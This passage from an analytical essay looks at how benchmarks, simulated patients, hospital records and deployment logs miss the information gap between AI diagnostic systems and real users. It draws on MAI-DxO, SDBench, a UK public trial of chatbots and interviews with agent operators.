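|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | \$2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | \$2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | \$7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, low-cost setting | 80% | \$2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 82% | \$4,735 |
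| Several MAI-DxO panels using o3 | 86% | \$7,184 |

The systems in the last four rows all use OpenAI's o3 model, so they have the same medical knowledge. In its low-cost setting, the panel was about as accurate as o3 alone for less than a third of the cost, which means it chose its questions and tests better.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected the antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending \$3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital from the start and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of \$795. A complete written case would have hidden this difference between the two systems, because it would have given both of them the patient's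 answer about hand sanitizer.

The comparison with physicians doesn't measure MAI-DxO's observability gap. A tester would also have to run the system with the full case file, minus the diagnosis, from the start. Earlier researchers gave models the journal's complete cases but asked for a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, so those models' scores aren't comparable with MAI-DxO's.

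### What simulated cases leave out

The gatekeeper answers every clear question in clinical language, without the misunderstanding, forgetting or embarrassment that can affect a real person's answers. SDBench therefore tests whether a player can choose what to ask and when to stop, but not whether it can get the answers from someone who is frightened or confused.

The gatekeeper also invents some of its answers. Players often asked for tests that the patient's real doctors never ran. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which hinted that the player was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues then had it make up a result consistent with the rest of the case. When physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, they flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. Still, the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis,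 so its invented results may fit that diagnosis better than real test results, which are sometimes wrong.

Another omission is that every patient in the journal's cases has something seriously wrong, so the benchmark can't show how often the system would find a disease in someone who is well. In an ordinary clinic that could matter more than the 83%. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a disease as rare as those in the journal, that the system recognizes it 83% of the time, and that it wrongly names such a disease in 2% of everyone else. The proportion of its alarms that are correct is then

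$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.83}{0.001 \times 0.83 + 0.999 \times 0.02} = 0.04.$$

Nobody has measured the 2%, which I have made up for the example, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

The physicians also worked under unusual conditions. They were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and they had to do everything by text chat.

*MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric interviews, where nearly all the information has to come out in conversation. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest specialized medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. Ratings of particular skills were more mixed. The best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) but lower for the professionalism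 of their interviewing (3.72 against 4.25), a rating that reflects how efficiently they gathered information. A test with complete written cases would have measured diagnostic rigour but missed the models' weakness in interviewing.

### When the user is a member of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that replaced the simulated informant with people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant.

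The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model: GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343) or Command R+ (314). The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Most did this for two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

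The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full scenario names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model with the full scenario picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
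| Participant picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, participants who used a model scored at least 60 points lower than the models alone at naming a relevant condition, and at least 12 points lower at choosing the right action. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the participants with a model named one, about 47% of those without a model would.

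Participants could have copied the whole scenario into the chat, so the unavoidable loss was close to zero. But part of the 60 points may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is less affected by this, since people wrote both sets of answers.

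The models' ranking didn't clearly carry over to the conversations either. Command R+ came last when given the full scenario, but a relevant condition came up most often in its conversations. The differences between the three models' conversations are small enough to be due to chance.

### Who failed to pass on what

The table shows that information is lost in both directions between participant and model. The average falls from 95% in the first row to 69% in the second because the model didn't get the facts it needed or misunderstood them. It falls by at least another 34 points in the third row, even though the right idea had already appeared on the participant's screen.

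To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16, either unprompted or because the model asked, but in the other nine the missing symptoms apparently never came up. One participant held back information to check whether the model's suggestions would fit it. Several mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

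The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it picked out a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", and wrote about that. In the full set of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

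Participants also had difficulty choosing between the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. A model that can identify the correct answer but presents it as one possibility among several may not give the user anything they can act on.

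Medical training doesn't reliably solve this problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the people using it.

Exam questions and simulated users, the usual substitutes for a trial with people, would not have revealed these results. The models' scores on 236 exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well participants did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people found hard.

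The trial took place in autumn 2024, and its models are far behind current ones. Newer models may ask better questions, as MAI-DxO does. Better medical knowledge alone would change little, because the trial's models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the facts. The participants also weren't ill. A real patient can notice symptoms that no scenario mentions, but may be too worried to describe them clearly.

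### Records from a working hospital

Tests on hospital records are closer to clinical practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of patients already treated in the hospital's emergency department. They graded its diagnosis at three points, from the first assessment on arrival to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, identifies the model as o1 and suggests that such models may be especially useful as a second opinion early on, when information is limited.

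This design is close to a paired test, because the patient stays the same while the amount of information grows. It also avoids invented results. But the hospital's staff had already decided what to ask and which tests to run. The study therefore shows how well the model reasons from an incomplete record, but not whether it would have noticed what was missing. Since the cases were over, the model's advice couldn't affect anyone's treatment. The synopsis recommends treating such models as an aid until researchers have tested them on new patients.

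EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans to do that with MAI-DxO at the same hospital. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. If the patients leave out as much as Bean's participants did, the results will show whether MAI-DxO's skill at questioning a gatekeeper carries over to patients.

### What operators check after release

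Few deployed agents go through trials like these. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that run agents for real users and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems. Of the 20 teams, 75% worked without a benchmark set, a fixed collection of tasks with known right answers. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data, and others adapted their agent so much for each client that no common test would fit. The researchers held the interviews in 2025 and found teams partly through their own contacts, so the percentage is only a rough guide to current practice.

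These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests instead of benchmarks. In an A/B test, the operator gives different versions of an agent to different users and compares the results. This can be a better way to choose between agents than a fully observable benchmark, because the relevant facts are hidden from the agents, as they will be in use.

An A/B test works only if the operator can see how well each version did. A failed compile reveals a software error immediately, but Pan and colleagues found that most agents don't get feedback that quickly. An insurance team, for instance, learns about its agent's mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

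In the survey, most operators (74%) therefore relied on human review to evaluate their agents, and 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. This limits the damage an agent can do, but a reviewer can also adopt its mistakes. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians, all trained to evaluate AI answers, worked through six written cases. Physicians with access to accurate AI suggestions averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who had errors planted in three of the suggestions. One of the faulty suggestions cited a test result that the physicians had never received. An operator who treats a reviewer's approval as proof that the agent was right will overestimate the agent.

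Some operators also hide information on purpose. One of the teams let its agent reach production systems only through an interface that concealed the systems' details, to keep the agent from doing harm. If the agent had full access in testing, its test score measures performance on an easier task than the one it has in deployment.

### Why logs don't show the gap

A deployment log can record the agent's observations and actions, but not the state, which nobody measured. Operators who had an easy and reliable way to record a relevant fact would usually pass it on to the agent, so the facts that stay hidden from the agent are mostly ones the operators don't know either.

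The correct answer sometimes becomes known later, but often only for some cases, and which ones depends on what the agent did. Suppose a medical chatbot advises 1,000 people, sending 200 to a doctor and telling the other 800 to stay at home. The doctors find that 60 of the 200 needed treatment, but the chatbot's log doesn't show how many of the 800 also needed it. If 2% did, the chatbot missed 16 people and caught $60/76$, or 79%, of those who needed treatment. If 10% did, it missed 80 and caught only 43%.

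The operator could find out more by calling a random 200 of the 800 a few weeks later. If four of them had needed treatment, the true rate among the 800 would probably be between about 0.5% and 5%, so the chatbot would have missed between 4 and 40 people. Even after 200 phone calls, the estimated share of cases it caught would still range widely, from 60% to 94%.

Even then, the operator would know only how well the chatbot did with the information it had. To estimate the observability gap, the operator would have to fill in the missing information for everyone they called, including people the chatbot had advised correctly, and then rerun the chatbot on the completed files.

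A log also can't show what the agent would have learned from a question it didn't ask. SDBench had this problem when players requested tests that were not in the records, so it used invented results. An operator who replays old conversations with a new agent has the same problem as soon as the new agent asks something different.

These gaps carry over into benchmarks that teams build from their own records. Of the five teams in Pan and colleagues' study that had a benchmark, four had assembled it from existing material such as logs, test cases and support tickets. People file support tickets only when they notice a problem. If the chatbot wrongly tells a person to stay at home and they later go to a hospital without complaining, there is no ticket. An expert who reads the log sees only the symptoms the person mentioned and an answer that is sensible for those symptoms.
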